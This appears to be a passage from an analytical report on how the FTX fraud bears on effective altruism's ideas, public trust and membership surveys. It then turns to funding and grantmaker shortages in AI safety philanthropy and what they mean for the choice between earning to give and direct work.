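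The customers also had nothing to gain from a gamble with their deposits, unlike a donor who risks his own money. If the gamble succeeded, they got their deposits back and Bankman-Fried kept the profit, but if it failed, they bore the loss. Someone who stakes $100 of his own on a 51 percent chance of doubling it, and otherwise loses it, gains $2 on average. A customer whose $100 is staked on the same bet loses $49 on average. No theory about how much risk a donor should take makes that a good bet for the customer, and Bankman-Fried never asked the customers whether they wanted to take it.

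Cowen's version of the game is harder to defend than a donor's gamble, because there are no other Earths to carry on if this one disappears. Bankman-Fried also had to assume that a second Earth is worth as much as the first, and that its value can make up for the deaths of everyone on this one. Many people who want to do the most good reject that assumption.

### Does earning to give invite wrongdoing?

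MacAskill suggested to Bankman-Fried, then a student, that he earn to give, so it is reasonable to ask whether the advice was at fault. Many people now equate effective altruism with earning to give. Futurism, reporting on the trial, described effective altruism as centred on making as much money as possible to help the world, although 80,000 Hours had been steering most people away from earning to give since 2015. Netflix's drama *The Altruists*, released in November 2026, is about how a noble cause can be used to justify unethical behaviour, according to The National's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

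Advice to earn to give could make fraud more likely in several ways. Someone who takes a job only for the income has less reason to care how the firm makes its money. Most of the movement's donations come from a few very rich people, which rewards pursuing a small chance of great wealth. People who depend on or admire a donor may not want to ask where the money came from.

There is little evidence that earning to give makes people more likely to commit fraud. Many people have done it, including the programmers in the 2013 Washington Post profile, and Bankman-Fried is the only one known to have committed a fraud on this scale. But huge frauds are rare in any group, so this doesn't prove that earning to give carries no added risk. A proper test would compare people who earn to give with other traders and founders, and nobody seems to have done one.

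Bankman-Fried's spending doesn't fit the theory very well either. Prosecutors said he stole $8 billion from customers to cover Alameda's losses. Even if every dollar of the Future Fund's grants and the Anthropic investment came from customers, together they would account for less than a tenth of that sum. Most of the missing money was not for charity, though he may have told himself that the rest would one day go there too.

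If the explanation is right, it matters most to people who hope to become billionaires by founding a company. A programmer who donates from her salary usually can't access customers' deposits, and she can give a useful amount without risking everything. So the case should make a graduate more wary of following Bankman-Fried's route, but it is little reason not to donate part of the salary from an ordinary well-paid job. Direct work doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since someone still has to decide whether to accept the billionaire's grant.

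### Did maximising wear down ordinary rules?

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky, who by then was helping to run Open Philanthropy, published an essay called "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He argued that people who try to maximise one thing will be tempted to sacrifice everything else to it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, which they can't reliably measure and don't agree about. Karnofsky thought most of them avoided the obvious dangers because they were moderate people with good judgement, and that the ideas themselves didn't give enough protection.

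In her testimony, Ellison described almost exactly what he feared. She began as an ordinary trader and learned from a colleague to see honesty as optional. The change was gradual, and she noticed how far it had gone only when she compared herself with who she had been when she joined Alameda.

MacAskill answered this charge on Twitter on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He wrote that if FTX's leaders had deceived people, they had entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community. He quoted passages that he and others had published before the collapse, warning against doing harm for the sake of good results. He also wrote that if goodwill from the association with his ideas had helped to conceal a fraud, he was ashamed.

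The passages are real, and they give two reasons for honesty: doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome, and calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost always mistaken. A strict utilitarian can accept only the second, which restrains him only while he doubts his own calculations. Bankman-Fried had unusually little reason to doubt his, having become a billionaire in his twenties by trusting his estimates of risk.

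MacAskill's 2013 advice has a related weakness. It relied on donors' moral sensitivity and like-minded friends to keep them honest. Ellison had like-minded colleagues at Alameda, but if her account is accurate, one of them was the bad influence, and she gradually became less morally sensitive.

In April 2024 MacAskill published further reflections on the case, in which he doubted that Bankman-Fried had calculated that fraud would do the most good. He cited Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who interviewed white-collar criminals and found that they had mostly not weighed costs against benefits. Fraud would also have been a terrible choice for anyone who made that calculation carefully, because discovery would destroy the fortune and the reputation of the causes it supported.

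This is a good reply to the claim that Bankman-Fried followed a utilitarian plan, but it is less effective against Ellison's claim, which is about habits. Most people never calculate whether to send a lender a false balance sheet, because they don't regard it as an option. Someone who has stopped believing in the rule against lying can send one under pressure without any calculation.

The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar made a broader criticism in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", published in Wired in March 2024. He argued that effective altruists' numbers give them a false sense of control over other people's lives, and that the people who bear the consequences cannot hold them to account. He was writing about foreign aid as well as FTX, and his attack on aid charities needs separate evidence. But his complaint about accountability fits the fraud well, because FTX's customers could not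 object to a gamble they did not know about.

Utilitarian ideas probably influenced Ellison and may have influenced Bankman-Fried. But many people who have never stolen anything hold the same ideas, so they can't be enough on their own to cause fraud. They seem most dangerous in someone who is very confident, has a lot of power and answers to nobody.

Such people also do direct work. A researcher who thinks her group will save the world might hide an embarrassing result, and a company's leaders might mislead a regulator because they think their rivals are worse. This explanation is therefore no reason to prefer research to donating, but it does give people in both careers a reason to rule out lying and stealing, whatever the expected value, and to be suspicious of a colleague who finds that naive.

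### The warnings from Alameda

Some people in the movement had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped start Alameda and left in the 2018 walkout. After FTX collapsed, she wrote that she and the others had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

In March 2023 Time reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had raised concerns about him with leaders of the movement, including MacAskill. According to the magazine, they said he had lied and refused to adopt standard business practices. Time also reported that none of the early employees had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and that they had no proof of a crime. An investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures later found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud.

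So the leaders had reason to doubt his honesty, but no particular reason to think he was stealing from customers. They could easily dismiss the warnings as one side of a bitter business dispute, and FTX's success made the people who had left look mistaken. Professional investors with more money at stake also trusted him. But even without suspecting theft, the leaders could have been more careful. They could have accepted some of his money without presenting him as a model for students, and kept people with roles in his foundation off the boards of charities he funded.

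Bankman-Fried himself blames poor management. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was having no dedicated risk team or chief risk officer. That was a failing, but a risk officer could not have managed risks that were hidden from him. Wang and Singh testified to hidden code and falsified revenue. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, said Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and wasn't surprised to hear that the facts supported none of them. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, and FTX needed directors and auditors who could overrule him.

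Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruism's philosophical thinking about risk in "How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen", published by Vox in December 2022. He also described Bankman-Fried as an inexperienced young hedge fund founder whose bad judgement hurt huge numbers of people, and thought the movement shared the blame. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to Matthews's section of Vox.

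The evidence for weak governance is better than the evidence about anyone's philosophy, since it includes documents, departures and a regulator's report. Weak governance explains why nobody stopped Bankman-Fried, but not why he wanted to steal. It also makes ordinary earning to give more attractive. A research group with fifty donors who each give $20,000 can lose any one of them, so it can safely ask awkward questions. If one person gave the whole $1 million, the group could not safely do either. Someone going into direct work should want to know how many funders her employer has and how many months it could survive without the largest.

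### One dishonest man

The simplest explanation is that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and would have cheated people whatever he believed. In November 2022, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was not all of it, but a lot. If he meant it, his talk of doing good served mainly to win people's trust.

It is hard to know how much of Bankman-Fried's messages to believe, because he sent them a few days after losing his fortune and has since given other accounts of himself. He told the Economist that several of his investments, including the one in Anthropic, had ideological motives. He had also given away about half his salary at Jane Street, long before he was famous enough to gain much from it. But Ellison recalled ambitions that were not especially altruistic. Fortune (2023) reported her testimony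 that he gave himself a 5 percent chance of becoming president of the United States.

Bankman-Fried's dishonesty doesn't explain why his colleagues took part in the fraud. Ellison, Wang and Singh all pleaded guilty. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign because he knew he was taking part in something "heinously criminal", but he signed blank checks that helped to hide where political donations came from. Ellison and Singh were effective altruists too. Loyalty, money and fear of causing a collapse may account for most of what they did, and people have gone along with fraud for the same reasons at firms where philosophy played no part. Still, Ellison said that Bankman-Fried's moral views had changed hers. Even if he didn't believe in effective altruism's ideas, they could have helped him to recruit people who did.

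Bankman-Fried's character was probably necessary for the fraud, but it is the part of the story least useful to other people choosing careers. A mathematician with offers from a trading firm and an AI safety group has no reason to change her choice because someone else stole. She does have reason to ask former employees about the person who would be paying her. In 2018 several people could have told her something useful about Bankman-Fried, most of it unrelated to his views on betting Earths on coin flips.

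## What surveys show about trust after FTX

The fraud could have damaged trust in effective altruism among three groups. Members might leave, stop giving or stop listening to the movement's leaders. The public might decide that the movement was a cover for theft. AI researchers, company leaders and officials might still worry about AI but not want to be associated with effective altruists. Surveys provide good evidence about members and the public, but almost none about the researchers and officials, whose opinion probably matters most to AI safety.

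### What members said

Rethink Priorities, which runs the movement's regular survey, added questions about FTX in December 2022 with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations people were asked to rate. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* is based on 1,312 people. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 who completed the main survey were willing to answer the extra questions, and another 300 answered them separately.

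Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. Their current ratings were 0.54 points lower on average, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

Respondents to Rethink Priorities had lost more confidence in effective altruism's people and institutions than in its ideas. Fifty-eight percent agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55 percent about the community and its norms, and 48 percent about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25 percent agreed that it had given them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, and 66 percent disagreed. On a separate question, 31 percent said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, not counting employees of FTX and Alameda. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy,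 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, though they trusted the Centre least of the three.

About 39 percent of members wanted the community to look very different as a result of the FTX collapse, and 42 percent did not. Nearly half thought the community had responded well so far.

Respondents who gave more priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, had fewer concerns on every question and were less likely to want big changes. So the members most likely to fund or work on AI safety were less concerned than those who mainly cared about global poverty. The most involved members worried more than others about effective altruism's leaders and organisations, and less about its philosophy.

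### How far to trust the satisfaction figures

The fall of 0.54 points depends on people's memories of how they had felt a month earlier, and a follow-up survey gives some reason to doubt such memories. Between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, the researchers asked 398 members how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. They could match some of these members to their 2022 answers. This group had given an average rating of 7.4 at the time but now remembered it as 6.9. That 0.5-point error is about as large as the whole drop reported in December 2022. The researchers suggest that people may have been remembering a slightly later time, when they knew more about the fraud.

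Faulty memory can't explain the whole drop. The 2022 survey opened before FTX failed, and people who answered after the collapse gave lower ratings than those who answered before it, whether or not they were heavily involved in effective altruism.

Satisfaction fell further, from 6.99 in the weeks after the collapse to 6.77 a year later, but then seems to have recovered. The average in the movement's main surveys was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 (from *EA Survey 2022*) and 7.11 in 2024. The difference between 2020 and 2024 is not statistically significant.

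This is less reassuring than it looks, because people who have left a movement rarely fill in its surveys. Suppose a community has 90 members who rate it 7.5 and ten who rate it 3, for an average of 7.05. A scandal makes everyone half a point less satisfied, and the ten unhappy members leave. The average in the next survey is 7.0, only 0.05 lower, because losing the lowest ratings offsets most of the drop in satisfaction.

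Nobody knows how many people left effective altruism after FTX collapsed. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* bases its 2024 results on roughly 1,850 respondents, about half as many as completed the 2022 survey. Departures may explain part of the drop, but so may weaker promotion or boredom with long questionnaires. The earlier survey could also have overrepresented angry people, since they sometimes have the strongest reason to answer.

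### Dropping the name

In December 2022, 38 percent of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. The follow-up survey asked what people had actually stopped doing:

| Change reported in the follow-up survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting it | 15% |
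| Permanently stopped promoting it | 6% |
| Stopped attending its events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any of its projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating to its projects | 3% |

The most common response by far was to continue the work but stop using the effective altruism label. A possible drawback is that a student who hears an argument about AI risk from someone who never mentions effective altruism may take up AI safety without coming across the organisations that could advise or fund her. But she may also avoid an association that would hurt her later.

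Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, while 29 percent said they had become more engaged. Forty-one percent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22 percent disagreed. Only people still willing to take a survey about effective altruism responded, so the results probably understate how many had stopped taking part.

### The public had hardly heard of it

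Most of the public has no view of effective altruism, so members' feelings are a poor guide to public opinion. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 12 percent would say they had heard of effective altruism. That figure may overstate awareness, because people often claim to know terms they don't. In the same survey, 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

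The researchers therefore asked people to explain the term. They judged that 1 to 2 percent of adults had some understanding of it, and that less than 1 percent could explain it unambiguously. Mentioning a scandal connected with the movement was enough to pass, so the count could include people who knew of it only through Bankman-Fried.

The FTX collapse doesn't seem to have made effective altruism widely known. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, before the collapse. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a response to a YouGov poll, found that real awareness was about 3 percent, or 1 percent by a stricter test, roughly matching the earlier polling. Further polls up to October 2023 showed no dramatic increase, though small changes would be hard to detect when so few people have heard of effective altruism.

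Far more Americans knew about FTX than about effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, 16 percent had heard of FTX and 20 percent of Bankman-Fried, both slightly lower than the previous summer. Most people who remember the fraud therefore couldn't say what effective altruism is.

Among the few people with an unambiguous understanding of effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is thin evidence that the scandal lowered the movement's reputation by more than a point, because the group was only 1 percent of the 5,600 people surveyed, or 56 people. People who have heard of FTX probably also follow the news more closely and have read other criticism of effective altruism, so the fraud can't explain the whole gap.

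This also makes the overall balance of opinion uncertain. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults in summer 2024, 51 percent of those who clearly understood effective altruism felt positive about it and 38 percent felt negative. With a looser test of understanding, the figures were 70 and 22 percent. In the 2025 survey, 65 to 70 percent were positive and 20 to 28 percent negative, depending on the test. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two surveys.

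In 2025, 57 percent of survey respondents who had never heard of effective altruism liked the idea after hearing a short description of it, 7 percent disliked it, and the rest were neutral. The description mentioned cost-effective charities and risks from AI but not Bankman-Fried. The organisations can presumably still recruit people who don't know the history, but these results don't show whether those people would stay after looking the movement up online.

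### Conferences and pledges

One commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* argued that various measures tracked by the movement itself had worsened clearly and substantially when FTX collapsed. Records of people's behavior support this for 2023 and 2024.

EA Global is a series of professional conferences for people already committed to effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs it, has published the number of applicants by year. Giving What We Can has a similar record of its new 10 percent pledges:

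| Year | EA Global applicants | EA Global attendees | New 10% pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | – | 533 |
| 2020 | – | – | 1,043 |
| 2021 | 1,768 | – | 1,231 |
| 2022 | 5,988 | – | 1,520 |
| 2023 | 4,036 | – | 584 |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 2,294 | 790 |
| 2025 | – | 2,943 | 1,080 |

Conference applications fell by 42 percent between 2022 and 2024. Each of those years had three conferences, so the totals are comparable, but the 2019 figure covers only two conferences and the 2021 figure only one. New pledges fell by 62 percent in a single year, to roughly their 2019 level.

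These drops are large and their timing fits the collapse, but 2022 was an unusual baseline. MacAskill toured that summer to promote *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, and effective altruism had never had so much publicity. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had also put $34 million into building the movement by June. FTX's money had paid for some of the growth that disappeared in 2023, and that growth might have disappeared even if members' trust in the leaders had not fallen.

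Money affected the conferences directly. Organisers gave less travel support and did little marketing. They list both among the likely reasons for the decline, along with a mistaken belief that it was hard to get in. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. That year, 360 people refused travel support for the Bay Area or London conference did not attend, though not necessarily for that reason. The organisers accepted a larger share of applicants in 2024 than in 2023, so the number they approved fell by only about 5 percent.

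Giving What We Can attributes its slower growth partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole. It also says it began to focus on recruiting pledgers only in early 2024, so its own efforts would explain some of the later recovery. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies also fell sharply during 2022, leaving some likely donors poorer.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare effective altruism with a similar movement that lost its largest new donor for a reason that didn't involve wrongdoing. If that movement's pledges had also fallen by 62 percent, distrust would account for little of the fall in effective altruism's pledges. No such movement exists, and nobody has found a good substitute.

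The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that participation grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 at each level of involvement the Centre tracks, after two years of moderate decline. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28 percent, and the June conference in London was the largest so far, with 1,596 people, according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025). The number of people completing online introductory courses rose from 561 to 769, but the number logging in to the movement's forum rose by only 1 percent. The Centre achieved the overall growth without spending more, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*.

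Pledges recovered too, though not completely. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* says new 10 percent pledges rose by 24 percent in 2025 and trial pledges, which last for a limited time, by 43 percent. Klijnstra, writing about the organisation's plans, put the number of new 10 percent pledges at 1,080 and the target for 2026 at about 1,500, which would almost match the record from 2022. (The table suggests faster growth in 2025 because Giving What We Can has counted 2024 in two ways. Its other figure for that year is about 900.)

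Giving What We Can found that only about 30 percent of its pledgers were recording donations through its platform five years after they signed. The problem is much older than FTX's collapse. Of 94 people who pledged in 2011, 59 recorded a gift in their first year and only 31 did so five years later, when Bankman-Fried was still at Jane Street. Some of the others may have kept giving without reporting it.

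### AI companies and officials

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers or policymakers about whether FTX's collapse made them avoid effective altruists, so the evidence comes from what particular people said and did.

Anthropic's leaders are the clearest example. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, formerly of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who had by then joined Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that her brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

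She can honestly reject the label, since many people who aren't effective altruists have relatives who are. But her remark is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders had changed their views about AI or broken with old friends. Many effective altruists found the remark evasive.

Dario Amodei has distanced himself from Bankman-Fried in particular. In a 2024 interview, he said he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried shares without voting rights and keep him off Anthropic's board, but that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out far worse than he had imagined. Critics wish the movement's charities had likewise taken the money while limiting the donor's power, roughly as Amodei did, though he described his caution only after the fraud was public.

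AI safety groups had less need to renounce the effective altruism label, because many of them had never used it much. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk doesn't mention effective altruism, and many AI professors and company leaders signed it six months after FTX failed. The scandal clearly hadn't stopped prominent people from speaking publicly about AI risk. It is less clear that the signatories were forgiving the center's connection with FTX, since they may not have known about it. The bankruptcy estate's court filing about FTX's payments to the center came only that October.

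Effective altruism had more trouble in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that a network of fellows funded through Open Philanthropy was advising Congress and federal agencies on AI. It quoted critics who feared that the network would focus lawmakers on far-off dangers and help the leading AI companies. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which returned its FTX grant. The government appointed him the next month.

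In both cases the main worry was about influence and bias, not stolen deposits. Critics could have raised it even if FTX had never existed, though the scandal may have made them more willing to raise it or others more willing to listen.

### The OpenAI dispute

The harm FTX did in the AI industry is especially hard to measure because OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, about two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

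Two of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Both lost their seats. Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars because they were afraid of its product. That explanation spread quickly, although the board said it had removed Altman over concerns about his honesty, and Toner has since said the same.

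The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Altman had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, told the news site Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism were, and that the world shouldn't rely on them.

An AI company had better reasons to distance itself from effective altruism after the OpenAI dispute than after FTX. Its investors could learn little from a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange about how effective altruists would behave on the company's board, but the OpenAI dispute seemed much more informative. By the time Daniela Amodei spoke to Wired, both events were more than a year old, and either could have made the effective altruist label unattractive. A company that wants government contracts and ordinary business customers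 might also have dropped the label without any scandal.

Members, by contrast, were still more bothered by FTX than by the OpenAI dispute, even though the follow-up survey opened less than four weeks after that dispute. The survey invited people to explain any dissatisfaction with the community. Of the 304 who answered, 13 percent named FTX as a very important reason, and about 4 percent named OpenAI. Concerns about how the movement chose its causes were more common than either, at 22 percent, and 16 percent thought it focused too much on AI, extinction risks or longtermism. People at AI companies would probably have answered differently.

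### Donating or working

None of these surveys included a question about whether FTX had changed anyone's opinion of earning to give or of direct work. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* comes closest, but it measured what organisations lack rather than trust. It asked 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders about funding needs and the value of different kinds of hire.

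In the follow-up survey, 4.3 percent of respondents said they had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, and 2.5 percent said they had stopped donating to them. Among 398 respondents, that is about 17 people and 10 people, so the difference could easily be chance. The survey also doesn't show how many had been working or donating in the first place.

The pledge figures don't settle the question either, because a researcher at an AI safety group can pledge a tenth of her salary, and a trader can give away half of his without taking a pledge. When new pledges fell by 62 percent, some of the people who would otherwise have pledged may have chosen direct work, and others may have lost interest in effective altruism.

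## After the collapse: whether AI safety lacks money or people

FTX's money had drawn many people into AI safety, and they remained after it was gone, but existing organisations couldn't hire them all. A researcher without a job could ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to work independently, but *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay from the period after the collapse, describes that fund as selective and short of money. The essay also mentions people at technology companies who worried about AI and would have joined a safety organisation, but wouldn't give up a salary for independent research.

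There were now fewer funders, more applicants and a higher bar for funding, so the reasoning that had led 80,000 Hours to move away from earning to give supported it again. By the start of 2025, Todd was telling donors that AI safety had unusually good uses for their money. About a year later, grantmakers were complaining that they had more money than they could spend.

### Calls to bring back earning to give

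After the collapse, one writer on the movement's forum assumed that money was again a main bottleneck and asked how the movement could get more people to earn to give. The writer thought the usual advice, to start a company or go into quantitative trading, was far too limited. Effective altruists had based their idea of a founder on Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and had assumed that the cheap money of those years would last. But the median founder of a billion-dollar company was already 34 when starting it. A graduate who wants to found a company might do better to work first at a growing start-up, where she could learn the business and own shares that might rise in value. The writer also wanted the movement to back founders who bind themselves to donate most of their shares, and to pay more attention to donors who aren't billionaires.

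A commenter replied that FTX had taught the opposite lesson, and that effective altruists should stop trying to acquire as much money as possible and look for people dedicated enough to work for very little. The first writer answered that one fraud doesn't show that nobody can make money honestly, and that the movement needed better governance as well as funds. Another commenter, a student working unpaid for an effective altruist organisation, also disagreed. Good co-founders had left the student's earlier projects for consulting firms, and the student thought capable people take low pay as a sign that others don't value them much.

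Low pay makes donations go further only if the right people still apply. It also favours those who can afford to work for little, such as students and people with family money.

### One funder and the work it left out

Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, made a more specific case for donating. He had first posted it in December 2024, after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. He estimated that more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

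- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether the systems are sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with effective altruism and includes Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- outreach to high-school students

Other work got less money than it could use. Many of the 20 or more AI think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation, and foundations can't give to political campaigns. Todd also thought Open Philanthropy was probably spending too little on technical safety nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them.

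He guessed that groups in the neglected categories could approach only about a quarter of the available money. In the grant round he had worked on, he estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. Suppose Good Ventures will fund any project within its limits that does at least 10 units of good per dollar. A project outside those limits then has to promise 15 to 30 units per dollar. The best rejected project does slightly less than 10 units per dollar inside the limits and nearly 15 to 30 outside them. A donor who can identify the best rejected projects therefore does 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar by giving where Good Ventures won't.

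This assumes that Good Ventures left these groups out for reasons unrelated to how much good they did. In some cases it may have been right not to fund the work, and a donor who looks only at what a big funder has rejected will find plenty of bad projects. Todd had at least assessed some of the groups himself. His fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million that round and gave over $19 million, but he thought there were still funding gaps worth filling.

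He also saw room for other donors to fund groups that Good Ventures did support. Many of them relied on it for about 80 percent of their income, which is dangerous, as FTX's grantees had learned. Open Philanthropy could also easily miss a new group that needed less than $250,000 or a quick answer.

### Two to five times as much good

Open Philanthropy agreed that it provided too large a share of the field's funding. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant.

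Part of the reason was the work that Good Ventures had chosen not to fund. Another part was that in politics it matters who the donor is, so Good Ventures can't replace some donors however much money it gives. A conservative group has more influence with conservative lawmakers if its money comes from recognisable conservatives, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European donors.

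Many grantees also wanted to take only a minority of their income from any one source. Suppose a group accepts one dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it gets elsewhere, and does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. If a new donor gives it $50,000, it can accept another $50,000 from Good Ventures, and the $100,000 does as much good as $200,000 of marginal grants. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its $50,000 on a marginal grant, so the net effect of the donor's $50,000 is equal to $150,000 of marginal grants.

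In general, if the group does *k* times as much good per dollar as the marginal grant, then:

*Value of the donor's dollar = 2k − 1*

When *k* is 1, the match adds nothing, because it only moves Good Ventures' money between equally good projects. When *k* is between 1.5 and 3, the donor's dollar is worth two to five of Good Ventures' marginal dollars. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain how it reached its own range, but matching could produce multiples of that size with groups that are only moderately better than the marginal one.

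The multiple can reverse a career decision. The mathematician in the earlier example could donate $150,000 a year as a trader, and her trading would do $10,000 of harm. At twice the value per dollar, her donations would be worth $290,000 after subtracting that harm, and she should choose research only if the second-best candidate were at least 58 percent worse than she is. At five times the value, they would be worth $740,000, which is more than her research would be worth even if nobody else would take the job.

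She might not get that multiple, though. Coefficient Giving was describing grants it could find for donors it advised, and it invited inquiries from people who planned to give at least $250,000 a year. Someone who gives $150,000 has to find grants herself or rely on a pooled fund. Coefficient Giving also wanted more donors, which gave it a reason to be optimistic. But it admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants and was catching up, and a funder has little reason to invent such a mistake.

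Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing funding gaps within a couple of years, and thought this made it more valuable to give right away. He was right that a lot more money was coming.

### The new money

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The later figures are much larger, but they mostly describe one funder:

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
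|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI safety funding from all donors | about $9 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving, technical safety grants only | $40 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, technical safety grants only | over $140 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety | over $400 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety (planned) | over $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving shared the $400 million figure privately with 80,000 Hours. It is higher than the published $351 million, presumably because it includes more kinds of work.

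Other funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from the middle of 2026, puts Longview Philanthropy's giving at about $60 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026. It projects that giving by the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will rise from nothing to $250 million. If its figures are right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from more than 70 percent to about 56 percent, even though its giving will more than double. Many of the figures are guesses. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is double its total for the first six months. The list may also count some money twice.

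Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and began only in 2024, received $50 million for two years. Each grant is larger than the total the FTX Future Fund had earmarked for AI by September 2022.

### Why money waits for staff

Before a foundation pays for a project, a grantmaker has to find it and judge whether the plan makes sense. She asks people who know the founders whether the team can carry it out, then persuades a senior colleague or the donor to approve the grant. Afterwards she checks on progress and decides whether to renew the grant.

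In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field is missing and looks for somebody to start it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes writing a proposal for an organisation that doesn't exist and pitching it to possible founders. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* partly to correct the idea that his job is sorting applications. He spends most of his time trying to get better ones. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for a recruiter because finding founders takes much more staff time than judging proposals.

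Suppose a foundation has $500 million to spend and ten grantmakers, each of whom can place $30 million a year. They place $300 million this year, leaving $200 million unspent. Someone who donates $150,000 to the foundation only adds to the unspent money, whereas an eleventh grantmaker would allow the foundation to spend another $30 million. The donor can still achieve something this year if she picks a project herself, because she then does the grantmaker's work as well as supplying the money.

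Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, or 70 to 90 if he included programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. While he worked at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals delayed too long or rejected because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were plausibly good enough to fund.

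Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted under his forum name, lukeprog (2026), that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

When the new grantmaker moves $30 million, their counterfactual impact is mostly the benefit of spending it sooner, because the foundation could otherwise spend the money later. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 10 percent, placing $30 million a year earlier is worth $3 million. If AI is advancing so quickly that a year's delay halves the value, it is worth $15 million. It could be worth more if the backlog keeps growing and some of the money would otherwise arrive too late to matter.

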